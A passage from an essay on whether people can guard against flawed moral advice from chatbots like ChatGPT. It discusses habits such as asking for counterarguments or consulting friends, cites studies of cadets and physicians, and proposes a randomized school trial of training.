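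Ostermaier proposes asking ChatGPT for the cons if it has given the pros, checking with another bot and talking to other people, and he would start teaching these habits at school. The cadet study suggests a problem with the first habit, since a student who always asks for the cons second may end up opposing whatever they ask about. Another bot may share the first one's errors. Talking to other people looks better, especially before asking the chatbot. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* also urges readers to ask a friend, and adds that people who tell someone about a moral problem often want closeness more than instruction. But it warns that people are poor judges of advice from anyone. In one series of experiments, people learning a word game did no better with advice from top scorers than with advice from low scorers.

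The limited evidence on training is mixed. A 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed recommendations, though training may be why the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. The cadets in the war dilemma had some training in ethical decisions, and almost half of them changed their answers after the first recommendation. Since there was no untrained group, we can't tell whether more would have changed their answers without training.

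A school could find out by teaching the course to a random half of its classes and giving every student moral advice a few months later. Some of the advice should be good, and some should leave out something important, like the promise to the father. If the course only taught distrust, students who took it would reject the good advice as often as the bad.
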